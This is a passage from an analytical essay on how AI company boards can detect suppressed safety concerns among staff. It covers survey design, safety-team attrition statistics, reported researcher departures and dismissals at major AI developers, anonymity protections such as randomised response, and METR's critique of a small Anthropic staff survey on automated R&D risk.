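A company-wide average can hide a sharp fall in one small team. Suppose that 80% of a company's 1,000 employees agree that it is safe to speak up. If the share among its 50 safety testers then falls from 80% to 40%, the company's average drops by only two points, to 78%. Results often differ between business areas. Underwriting and customer service staff were among the most negative in APRA's pilot, and *From risk to resilience* (Smith, 2025) identified claims and technology staff as the main areas of concern in APRA's latest insurance survey. The board should see separate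 results for the teams closest to the danger, as far as anonymity in small groups allows.

A company can report survey results separately for executives, middle managers and other employees. Directors should be particularly wary if executives are the most confident group, because executives write most of the board's papers. A board could also ask executives to guess junior staff's answers before seeing them. Large errors would show that the executives had misjudged how safe junior staff feel.

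If 42% of staff respond to a survey and 80% of them feel safe, the true share across the company could be anywhere from 34% to 92%, depending on how the others feel. The extremes are unlikely, but frightened employees may be the least willing to respond. The company should publish the response rate with every result and track it by team, since a sudden fall is a warning sign. It can also keep the survey short and have an outside firm contact a random sample of those who did not reply.

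APRA included a question in its survey solely to check whether people were paying attention. In the pilot, 20% of respondents failed it and APRA discarded their answers, which left usable responses from only about half of those invited. Among banks, the failure rate was 6% to 7%. An AI company could easily copy this check.

Employees who doubt that a survey is anonymous may give the answers that look loyal. DNB's inspectors try to build trust in person first, and people are often surprised by how much they share. For a questionnaire, it helps if an outside firm keeps the individual answers and tells staff beforehand what their employer will receive. APRA ran its original survey itself, which provided some of this independence, while the pulse check relies more on employees' trust in their employer.

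A manager whose bonus depends on the team's survey score has a reason to coach staff to answer favorably, for example by telling them how a good score would benefit everyone. Some Wells Fargo employees went further and tampered with customer surveys to protect their scores. A company can reduce the temptation by leaving survey scores out of managers' pay. It can also ask respondents whether anyone suggested how they should answer, and interview a few people from any team whose score improves suddenly.

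### Questions an AI company could ask

The EU's Code of Practice encourages anonymous staff surveys, but no frontier developer appears to have published the results of one. Some may run such surveys privately. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, an outside group, has surveyed company insiders. Surveying from outside avoids the employer's influence but makes it hard to reach a representative group.

An AI company can take questions from existing surveys. APRA has published its survey statements, and the Banking Standards Board's *Annual Review 2018/2019* includes the British questionnaire. But most of APRA's statements cover the general atmosphere, so a company also needs to ask what happened to particular concerns.

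The 2018 British survey partly did this by asking about the experiences of people who had spoken up and of people who had concerns but kept silent. *Speaking up*, published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, also cites 2017 research in which some employees raised concerns and heard nothing back. The eight questions below draw on these sources.

| Question or statement | Answers | Published basis |
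|---|---|---|
| In the past year, did you have a safety concern about a model, practice or decision here? | Yes; no | FSCB studied people with concerns, including those who stayed silent |
| Did you raise it, and where? | With a manager; in a review; through a formal channel; outside the company; nowhere | The same 2018 survey |
| If you did not raise it, what was the main reason? | Fear; no point; no proof; did not know where to go | FCA describes staff asking whether speaking up is safe and worth it |
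| If you raised it, what happened? | No reply; a reasoned answer; a change; bad treatment | FCA cites concerns that received no response |
| It is safe to speak up in my part of the company. | Agree to disagree | APRA has an almost identical statement |
| I would worry about the consequences for me if I raised a concern. | Agree to disagree | FSCB reported the share of staff with this worry |
| I would feel confident reporting a breach of our safety framework. | Agree to disagree | IBCB found a difference between sharing opinions and reporting wrongdoing |
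| People who identify a safety risk get recognition, even if it delays a release. | Agree to disagree | APRA asks about recognition and reward for managing risk |

People with several concerns should answer the first four questions about the most serious one. The form should allow more than one answer on where they raised it and what happened.

The answers can help explain a low number of reports. Suppose 600 people respond to the survey at the company with 1,000 employees and 12 safety reports in a year. If seven had a concern and all seven used a formal channel, the company probably has few concerns and staff who report them. If 60 had a concern and only six used a formal channel, about 10% of concerned employees reported, with a plausible range of 4% to 21%. Almost the same number of people reported in both cases, but in the second, 54 respondents had a concern they did not take to a formal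 channel.

What those 54 did instead also matters. If most of them told a manager and received a reasoned answer, the company may only need better records, but if most told nobody because they were afraid, the board has found a problem it could not have seen from the 12 reports.

The estimate will be too optimistic if frightened employees skip the survey or deny having had a concern. The company can partly check the estimate against its own files. If an estimated 40 people used the formal channel but the files contain only 12 reports, some reports may have gone missing, or staff may count a conversation with a manager as a formal report.

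## Departures from safety teams

A staff survey misses people who have already left the company, and they may have had stronger objections. Their resignations are hard for a board to overlook. But AI researchers get so many good job offers that many would leave even without safety concerns, so a board needs to know how many departures are normal and what else could explain them.

### What to count

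The basic measure is the safety teams' attrition rate compared with the rest of the company's. Suppose four people leave a safety team of 40 in a quarter, which is 10%. If 30 of the company's other 1,000 employees left in the same quarter (3%), the safety team stands out. If 100 left (10%), the cause was probably company-wide, such as a chance to sell shares.

The fairest comparison for safety staff attrition is with colleagues who could find work elsewhere just as easily. In the *State of Talent Report* (2026) by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, attrition at large technology companies was about 9% for engineers and 13% for sales and design staff. Safety engineers could therefore leave at a lower rate than sales staff but a higher rate than other engineers.

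A board can learn more from several other measures:

- Regretted departures are resignations of people the company wanted to keep. The leaver's manager often decides who counts, so a manager who drove out a persistent critic could record the loss as unregretted.
- Tenure at exit is how long leavers had worked there. Several people leaving within months may have found that the job was not what the company had promised.
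- Losses of senior people need listing by name, because the head of safety counts as only one departure in the attrition rate.
- The vacancy rate is the share of approved posts that are unfilled. It can rise because nobody wants the jobs, or because the company has just created many new ones.
- Transfers out of safety work don't affect the company's attrition rate, because the person is still an employee.
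- Stated reasons come from exit interviews and resignation letters.

Transfers are the easiest of these to miss. Suppose three members of a 40-person safety team resign in one year, nine move to product teams and 12 new people join. Headcount is still 40 and attrition is 7.5%, but only 28 of the original 40 (70%) still do safety work. A company can track this by listing its safety staff by name every January and checking a year later what each person is doing.

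### What one bad quarter means, and what two mean

If the team's normal attrition is 12% a year, it should lose 4.8 people a year, or 1.2 a quarter. Under the Poisson distribution, which assumes that people leave independently, four or more would leave in about 3.4% of quarters. Such a quarter could still occur by chance, since the probability of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.966⁸, or about 24%. With five such teams, the probability that at least one has such a quarter within a single year is about 50%.

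The answer depends heavily on what is normal:

| Normal yearly attrition | Expected departures per quarter | Chance of four or more in a quarter | Chance of at least one such quarter in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.9 | 1.3% | 10% |
| 12% | 1.2 | 3.4% | 24% |
| 18% | 1.8 | 11% | 60% |

A single bad quarter, in which four or more people leave, is still evidence that attrition has risen. Suppose the board thinks there is a 10% chance that the team's attrition has tripled from 12% to 36%. At the higher rate, about 48% of quarters would be bad, 14 times as many as at the normal rate. One bad quarter should raise the board's estimate from 10% to about 61%, and a second to about 96%. At the normal rate, the chance of two bad quarters in a row at some point in two years is under 1%.

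After one quarter with unusually many departures, the board should ask who left, where they went and whether any of them had raised a safety concern. After two in a row, it should assume that something has changed and have someone outside the management chain talk to the people who left and those who stayed. The board can't tell from the figures alone whether people are leaving because of a safety problem, a bad manager or a competitor's higher pay.

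These probabilities are too low if people leave together, for example when someone founds a start-up and brings friends along. If departures always came in pairs and the average stayed at 1.2 people a quarter, four or more would leave in about 12% of quarters. Two bad quarters might also have a single cause, such as one founder who recruits former colleagues for six months.

A quarterly threshold can also miss a steady loss. A team that loses three people every quarter never reaches a threshold of four, but it loses 12 in a year, which would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The board should therefore also check the yearly total.

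Departure totals over longer periods can sound worse than they are. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 13 of the 29 people named as authors on the paper about AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, have left DeepMind. The paper appeared in 2021, so about 11% left each year, which is close to the normal rate in the example. But according to the Financial Times, DeepMind also moved most of the authors to other projects in a single year, which an attrition rate would not show.

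### OpenAI's losses in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, gave the best-known count of departures from a safety team. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that about 30 people at the company had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that about 16 were left by August. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

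Those who left OpenAI included Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. They had jointly led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, and OpenAI dissolved the team after they left. Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike publicly blamed the company's priorities for his decision. John Schulman, a cofounder, also resigned.

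If the fall took eight months, a team of 30 with 12% yearly attrition would normally lose two or three people in that time. The probability of losing 14 by chance would be less than one in a million. Even if the true numbers were somewhat different, or friends had left together, it is hard to believe that this was ordinary turnover.

The count has weaknesses because Kokotajlo decided who qualified as AGI safety staff and had left the company by the time he gave the final figure. He could not speak for everyone's reasons for leaving, but he suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was unprepared for AGI. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up".

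OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about risk was crucial. In Goldman's account, the spokesperson neither confirmed nor disputed the count. OpenAI still had people working on the safety of its existing models, and Kokotajlo said some of the remaining AGI safety staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, also left, and OpenAI moved his staff to other teams. Fortune (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the situation, that staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before its launch. A board that saw the departures could have checked a claim like that against the company's testing records, without deciding whether each departing employee's fears about AGI were right.

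Kokotajlo said he had begun to think about leaving before the board briefly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He stayed for at least five more months. A board may therefore learn of a departure well after the concerns that caused it arose, and an earlier conversation might have been more useful.

### Departures in 2026

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week and noted that the reasons varied.

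Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Joshua Achiam, who had worked on safety and policy there for nearly nine years, announced his departure the same month. AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), relaying a Wired report, says he told staff that no single incident prompted his decision.

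In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post on X that drew more than 115 million views. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. This gave Anthropic's directors no particular breach to investigate, but his objection to the company's whole strategy is a matter for the board even if every team follows the rules.

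A safety team's attrition rate would also not have included Coxon. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model. A company that wants to know about leavers' safety concerns has to ask technical staff outside its safety teams too.

David Robinson left OpenAI around the start of October. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped draft the company's safety framework, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. In an essay in The Atlantic, he criticised OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening safeguards. He wanted its planning to be more like that of a nuclear power plant. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models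 when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

A board can test Robinson's reasons more easily than a general fear of extinction. He knew what the company had published about each release, so directors could ask him which launches went ahead without enough care and then read the files.

Coxon and Robinson both cited the recent security incidents in which AI agents had attacked other organisations' systems. Both men were partly reacting to events that everyone in the industry knew about, so what each saw for himself is more useful to a board, which should not treat their resignations as two independent discoveries of danger.

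Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had raised concerns about new model designs whose reasoning humans would find harder to follow. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking rules on sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

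Outsiders cannot settle that dispute. But a report to the board that listed "three dismissals for policy violations" would leave out that all three had been pressing the company on safety. A director should therefore see the file whenever someone leaves, willingly or not, within a year of raising a safety concern. Korbak also said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise such concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, so the board should check this with current staff.

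### Retention figures for the largest developers

There appear to be no public figures on how many safety staff each company keeps, but two firms have compiled broader data. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, SignalFire measured how many employees who joined between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. Nolan reports that Zeki Data, a British data company, compared hires with departures in research and advanced engineering.

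| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied loss per year | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 in 2025 |

The third column assumes that the same share left in each of the two years. A safety team of 40 that lost people at OpenAI's implied annual rate of 18% would have four or more departures in a quarter about once every two years, so its board would have less reason for alarm at such a quarter than Anthropic's would.

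SignalFire's figures are also old. They showed DeepMind doing almost as well as Anthropic, but Zeki found that DeepMind's hires per departure had fallen from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in 2026. Slower hiring can partly explain a fall like that. A company that loses 100 people a year has a ratio of five if it hires 500 and two if it hires 200.

Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people at ten companies. It left out managers and executives, so its figures would miss a head of safety who resigned. The figures also can't show whether safety researchers left faster than their colleagues.

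### Pay, shares and reorganisations

Money explains many departures. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Generous pay does not always keep people. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer left DeepMind for OpenAI, although Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his start-up's team.

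Where people go after leaving can help separate these motives. According to Fortune (2025), SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way round. Some may have preferred Anthropic's approach to safety, but others may have wanted to join a fast-growing company while its shares were cheap. The board has more reason to suspect a safety concern when someone takes a pay cut to work on safety at a nonprofit.

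Many people wait until their next shares vest (become their own property) before resigning, so a cluster of departures just after a vesting date may reflect decisions made over the previous year. OpenAI has sped up vesting for new employees to fend off recruiters, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, which could also mean they give up less money if they leave early. A company can check whether vesting explains a cluster of safety-team departures by comparing safety staff with colleagues on other teams whose shares vested on the same day.

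Coxon left after four months, two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it doesn't show that he was right. He still had a financial stake in the industry through his OpenAI shares.

Attrition figures can miss departures from safety teams when a company reorganises. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and moved all seven members to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports. Attrition was zero because nobody left the company. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation and said the seven would do similar work in their new teams, according to Data Phoenix. That may be true, and a board could check by asking each of them six months later how much time they still spent on their old work.

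### When hardly anyone leaves

Low attrition can be as ambiguous as a low number of reports. People may stay because they are content, because they have valuable unvested shares, or because they think they can do more good inside. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that when Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger's concern would not have appeared in any count of departures, though he did voice it. A colleague who agreed with both men but said nothing would have left no trace in the figures.

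Attrition can also fall because the people with concerns have already left, as Hirschman's account of exit would predict. Suppose 10 members of the team of 40 have serious concerns and half of them leave each year, compared with 8% of the others. The team loses about seven people in the first year. If their replacements have no such concerns, it loses about five in the second year, even though the company has fixed nothing. Kokotajlo warned of a related danger at OpenAI, where he thought majority opinion and staff incentives shaped which views seemed reasonable.

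A board should therefore be wary when attrition falls soon after a wave of resignations, especially if objections in release reviews fall too.

### Asking leavers about safety

People leaving a company have good reasons to give a harmless answer in an exit interview. They may need a reference, own shares whose value depends on the company's reputation, or want to come back, as the researcher Barret Zoph did at OpenAI. They can say they got a better offer, which is often true and offends nobody, even if they only started looking after a manager dismissed their concern. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, employees often kept quiet at work to protect their relationships, and those relationships continue after they leave. Some leavers have also been bound by agreements like OpenAI's old exit terms.

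An outsider might get franker answers by interviewing people some months after they leave. Four months after he left, Kokotajlo described to Goldman a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AGI risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was acceptable to publish. A manager conducting an exit interview would have been reluctant to write that down. But one willing critic can't show that later interviews are generally more accurate. Former employees may become less afraid to speak over time, but their grievances can grow just as easily.

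The most useful question would not be about the reason for leaving. Someone who resigns for more money may still know about a skipped test. A company could ask every technical leaver: "Do you know of a safety concern about a model, practice or decision here that the company has not properly dealt with?" A second question could ask how much this affected their decision to go. The answers could reach the board as follows:

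1. Before the person's last day, an outside firm asks both questions. It also asks people whom the company has dismissed and those who are moving out of safety work.
2. The company confirms in writing that an honest answer will not breach any confidentiality agreement or affect the person's shares, severance pay or references.
3. The firm sends the answers, in the leaver's own words, to the director who chairs the committee responsible for safety. If the leaver thinks the danger is urgent, the answers go the same day.
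4. The director decides who should investigate. The leaver's manager doesn't see the answers unless the leaver agrees, though the manager may have to respond to the allegation itself.
5. The firm asks again after six months, when the person has settled into a new job, and tells them what the company did about the first answer.

The firm should promise confidentiality rather than anonymity, because a director who knows that only one person left the biology team last month can tell who wrote the answer.

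With about five departures a year from a team of 40, the chair can read every answer in full. It would also help to ask the first question of people who are staying. If three of five leavers know of an unresolved concern but only one in ten of their colleagues does, the concern may well be driving people out. If most of their colleagues also know of one, that knowledge explains less about why the five left, but such widespread unresolved concerns are a larger problem for the company than attrition.

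## Anonymity and small numbers in team surveys

Current staff will say whether they know of an unresolved safety concern only if they believe nobody can trace the answer to them. Members of the most important teams have good reason to doubt this. A team that tests models for biological risks may have 15 members, only one of whom is a virologist. Teammates read each other's documents every day and know each other's writing styles. If a questionnaire asks for team, job level and years of service, those three answers may identify many of them.

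### How two averages can reveal one answer

Suppose 12 members of a team rate the statement "It is safe to speak up here" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The company has promised them anonymity and shows their manager only averages. The team's average is 3.75. The manager then filters the results by office and finds that the 11 members in London average 4.00. The remaining member works in Paris, and the manager can calculate that person's answer:

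12 × 3.75 − 11 × 4.00 = 45 − 44 = 1

Statisticians call this differencing. It also works across two surveys if one person leaves between them and everyone else gives the same answers again, though the manager has to guess that they did. Rounding to one decimal place wouldn't protect the Paris tester, because averages of 3.8 and 4.0 still mean that the tester's answer was 1 or 2.

### Minimum reporting groups

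Companies usually set a minimum reporting group, often five to ten respondents, and don't show results for smaller groups. Both groups in the example above have more than ten members, so this rule would allow both results. The company would also have to block any pair of results whose groups differ by only a few people. The simplest way to do this is to fix the groups before the survey and give managers no filters.

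Readers can work out a small team's hidden result if the company publishes the totals around it. Suppose the company reports that 70% of a 40-person department, or 28 people, feel safe, and that 27 of the 36 people outside one four-person team do. Readers can then subtract to find that only one of the four feels safe. A minimum group size can also fail to protect anonymity when everyone gives the same answer. If all 12 members of a team answer 1, the lowest possible score, the average reveals every answer.

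The threshold can also hide the team that the board most needs to hear from. If the threshold is ten and nine members of a team of 15 respond, the results omit that team. The board should at least receive a list of the omitted teams and their response rates.

Written comments are harder to protect than scores. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) showed that a language model with internet access could identify people from pseudonymous profiles and conversations with high precision, matching work that would take a human investigator hours. The people identified included participants in Anthropic Interviewer, a project in which an AI model interviews people. A manager trying to work out who wrote a quoted comment has only 15 candidates, and probably has years of their messages to compare it with.

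An outside firm can paraphrase comments to disguise the writer's style, but the content may still identify the writer. If only one person ran the toxicity tests, a complaint that the tests were too short is easy to trace to that person. The firm could ask respondents whether it may pass on each comment, and in how much detail.

### Randomised response

A statistical method called randomized response protects people even if someone sees their individual answers. It adds chance to the answers, so that no single answer proves anything about the person who gave it. Warner proposed the method in a 1965 article because people refuse or evade sensitive questions, according to *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework* (Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen, 2019).

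In one version, each employee privately tosses a coin before answering "Do you have an unresolved safety concern?" If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone with a concern therefore says "yes" with probability ½ + ¼ = ¾, and someone without one says "yes" with probability ¼. If p is the share of staff with a concern, the expected share of "yes" answers is

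¾p + ¼(1 − p) = ¼ + ½p

Rearranging this gives the estimator:

estimated p = 2 × (share of "yes" answers) − ½

Suppose six members of a team of 30 have a concern, so p is 20%. On average the team gives 10.5 "yes" answers, or 35%, and the formula turns this back into 20%. But the coins rarely produce exactly the average. Each answer has a variance of ¾ × ¼ = 3/16, whether or not the person has a concern. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

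2 × √(3/16 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.158

That is about 16 percentage points, or nearly five people. A board would learn that about six people have a concern, give or take five. The team would give so few "yes" answers that the estimate would be negative about one time in ten.

Differential privacy measures how much protection the coins provide. It limits how far one person's data can change the probability of any result others might see. Its local version applies to each answer separately. A method has a privacy loss of at most ε if no recorded answer is more than e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under another. A loss of zero means the recorded answer reveals nothing about the true one. Here, a "yes" is three times as likely from someone with a concern as from someone without one (¾ against ¼), and the reverse is true of a "no", so the privacy loss is ln 3, or about 1.1.

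How much suspicion an employee faces after answering depends on what the manager already believes. *Respondent privacy and estimation efficiency in randomized response surveys* (2013) describes measures based on "revealing probabilities", the chance that someone belongs to the sensitive group given their answer. If the manager initially thinks each employee has a 20% chance of having a concern, a "yes" raises that to 43% and a "no" lowers it to about 8%. An employee who answers "yes" can still plausibly deny having a concern, but is under more suspicion than before.

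More privacy would make the estimate much worse. If staff answered truthfully only a quarter of the time, the privacy loss would fall to about 0.5, but the standard error would rise to 35 points. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) cites a proof that randomised response, with suitable probabilities, gives the most useful information possible about a yes-or-no attribute at a given local privacy loss. The coin version above uses those probabilities, so scrambling the answers of a team of 30 in another way would not give more useful information at the same privacy loss.

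### Whether people answer more openly

A practical weakness of randomised response is that people may ignore the coin. An employee with nothing to report may dislike saying "yes" just because a coin landed heads. If everyone without a concern refused, the team of 30 would give about 4.5 "yes" answers, and the formula would estimate that minus 20% of the team had a concern. Anyone who said "yes" would also lose their protection, because every "yes" would come from someone with a concern.

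Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, cite tests that found a lot of such non-compliance. They acknowledge that randomised response has done better than direct questions in large one-off surveys, but think it suits companies poorly because employees are surveyed repeatedly and learn to give the safe answer.

One study tested a method in which survey software records a random fifth of respondents as "yes" whatever they say, and leaves the other answers unchanged. The study surveyed 2,245 workers by phone at two plants of a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer, and randomly assigned them to different versions of the survey. With direct questions, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment by their supervisor, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threatening behaviour. With the new method, the rates were about 6%, 7% and 14% after correcting for the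 automatic "yes" answers.

This is good evidence that deniability can make people more open, because workers were randomly assigned to receive it. But it is only one experiment, on harassment in factories, and nobody appears to have repeated it with AI researchers. They would understand the statistics more easily, but might be more suspicious of software their employer had chosen.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that leaving out the names of workers' teams and supervisors didn't significantly increase reporting. Without those names, it's impossible to tell where the problem is. An AI company that removes team names from its survey might therefore lose the most useful information without getting much more candid answers.

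The estimate is more precise still if the software fixes the number of automatic answers in advance, instead of choosing separately for each person. If exactly six of the 30 answers are automatic, the surveyor knows how many to subtract and is uncertain only about how many of those six people would truthfully have answered "yes" anyway. This method protects respondents somewhat less if the records leak.

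A list experiment avoids recording anyone's answer to the sensitive question. Half the team receives four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and the other half receives the same four plus "I have an unresolved safety concern". Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of the team with an unresolved concern.

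The table compares these methods for the team of 30 in which six people have a concern. It assumes that everyone follows the instructions and that, in the list experiment, the number of harmless statements that are true of a person typically varies by about one between people.

| Method | Standard error in percentage points | Chance that a recorded "yes" is from someone with a concern | What staff have to trust |
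|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0 | 100% | The surveyor will protect the answers |
| Coin tossed by each person | 16 | 43% | Colleagues will obey the coin |
| Automatic "yes" with a one-in-five chance for each person | 8 | 56% | The software works as promised |
| Exactly six automatic "yes" answers | 4 | 56% | The software works as promised |
| List experiment | 38 | No separate answer recorded | Nobody will report that all five statements are true |

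The automatic methods look much better than the coin partly because they protect only people who say "yes". A recorded "no" proves that the person said "no", so the formal privacy loss of these methods is infinite. This may be acceptable, since few employees would mind their manager knowing they had no concerns.

Ordinary survey software may not support randomised response techniques. Singh, Bhattacharyya and Bandyopadhyay (2021) observe in *A Shiny Application for Conducting Electronic Surveys Using Randomized Response Techniques* that standard electronic surveys lack an effective way to include randomisation, and they provide code for an application that has one.

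### Pooling answers and using an outside surveyor

A company can reduce the error by combining several surveys. If the team of 30 used the coin method every quarter and the share with a concern stayed the same, the standard error of the yearly average would be 8 points instead of 16. But the average would come too late to help with most releases, and would make any change during the year harder to see.

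Repeated answers also reduce privacy. If someone can link a person's four answers, the total privacy loss can reach 4.4, and four "yes" answers in a row would raise a manager's suspicion from 20% to 95%. The surveyor should therefore not keep an identifier that connects one quarter's answers with the next.

An outside body could instead pool similar teams from several developers. Five teams of 15 would provide 75 respondents and reduce the standard error of the coin method to ten percentage points. The result would describe biological testers across the industry, but no board would learn from it whether its own team was unhappier than the others.

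An outside body is more useful for running the software. Boudreau and colleagues note that the automatic method depends on respondents trusting the surveyor, who can earn that trust over a long relationship with the workforce. They think randomised response may be better for a one-off survey by an unfamiliar firm, because respondents flip the coin themselves.

### The survey of 16 people at Anthropic

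A small survey can mislead even when nobody is hiding anything. In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, which might speed up technical progress dangerously. Most of the company's tests for this had become too easy for the model, so a survey of 16 technical staff became the main evidence. Anthropic asked them whether, within three months and with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Its *Risk Report* (2026) stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, which was a probability above 50% that it could.

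*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, examined the survey questionnaire. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. Even if everyone chose that answer, the survey could not show that the risk was very low. METR rated this a significant issue and the sample size a minor one. That seems right, because a thousand people choosing that answer would have left the same doubt.

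Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been forecasting a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of the exchanges. It noted that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result towards reassurance. One of the five never gave a direct answer about the threshold, and METR (2026) objected in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a "no".

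The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its introduction called the survey a main input on "ruling out" a higher risk level, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended using neutral wording, surveying more people, and either adding an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents enter their own percentage.

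METR still agreed that the risk from this model was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. The survey supported this conclusion, which was probably correct, but did not establish it. The missing detail matters more as models improve. In November 2026, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

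Staff opinion remains useful when it can be compared with other evidence. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR itself used informal Slack polls and staff interviews alongside benchmark scores in a wider assessment that month.

### Confidential surveys and anonymous conversations

Anthropic could question the five because it knew who they were. Many staff surveys that companies call anonymous are only confidential, because the survey firm can connect answers to names. Employees can sometimes tell, because reminders that go only to people who have not responded show that someone is tracking who has.

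A company should say whether its survey is confidential or anonymous, because each has a drawback. A confidential survey lets the company ask respondents what they meant, but they have to trust the company and its security. An anonymous survey requires less trust, but if a tester writes "we skipped a test", nobody can ask which one.

A two-way anonymous channel, like the AI Office's secure inbox, solves much of this problem. At the end of the survey, the tester could follow a link to such an inbox, describe the concern and receive a random code for logging back in. The inbox should be kept separate from the survey answers, or a detailed message could expose the tester's other answers. Randomised answers can't lead to such a conversation by themselves, because asking someone to explain a "yes" means asking whether the coin produced it.

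### What a team of 15 can tell a board

If all 15 members of a team answer a direct question honestly and three have a concern, the board knows the exact number, with no sampling error. If only 12 respond and two of them have a concern, the true number is between two and five.

Protecting the answers makes the count less certain. The coin method would have a standard error of 22 percentage points, or more than three people, so a team with no concerns could easily look like one in which three people have them. With exactly three automatic "yes" answers, the estimate would be within one person of the truth about nine times in ten. A company could reasonably use this method if staff trust the outside firm, and otherwise ask directly through the most independent surveyor it can find.

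Boards should ask for counts rather than averages, which make small changes look like trends. If one person on a team of 15 changes their score from 5 to 1, perhaps because of a single bad week, the average falls by 0.27. But one person's concern can be serious. In the Bangladeshi factories, a team with one victim of sexual harassment had only an 8% chance of having a second, so a rule that required two complaints would have missed most cases. Similarly, a tester may be the only person who has seen a dangerous result.

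A questionnaire of this kind can't show whether three people share one concern or have three different ones, or whether a colleague has already answered those concerns, so someone has to talk to them to find out. Anthropic's 2025 study of how AI was changing its engineers' work combined a survey of 132 people with 53 interviews, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025).

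An outsider could interview everyone on a team of 15, so that having an appointment wouldn't show colleagues who was worried. At half an hour each, the interviews would take about a working day. The interviewer could ask each person what they had seen, who else knew and what evidence would change their mind, then agree with them on which details the board may hear.

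## Telling safety objections from other disagreement

An interviewer who talks to everyone on a testing team will hear concerns about more than the tests. One person thinks the whole industry is moving too fast, another objects to a military contract, and a third dislikes the plan to put advertising in the chatbot. They may all be right, but a board would learn little about how dangerous its company's models are now by counting these objections together. If the board counts only some of them, someone has to choose which, and that person may choose badly or have a reason to leave some out.

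### Four tests for an objection

Whoever reads an objection can ask four questions about it:

1. Does it name a fact that someone can check, such as a missing test?
2. Does it point to a commitment that the company has broken?
3. Does it explain how harm would come about?
4. Does the person know about the matter directly, from their own work?

The table applies these tests to five invented objections.

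| Objection | Checkable fact | Broken commitment | Mechanism of harm | Direct knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
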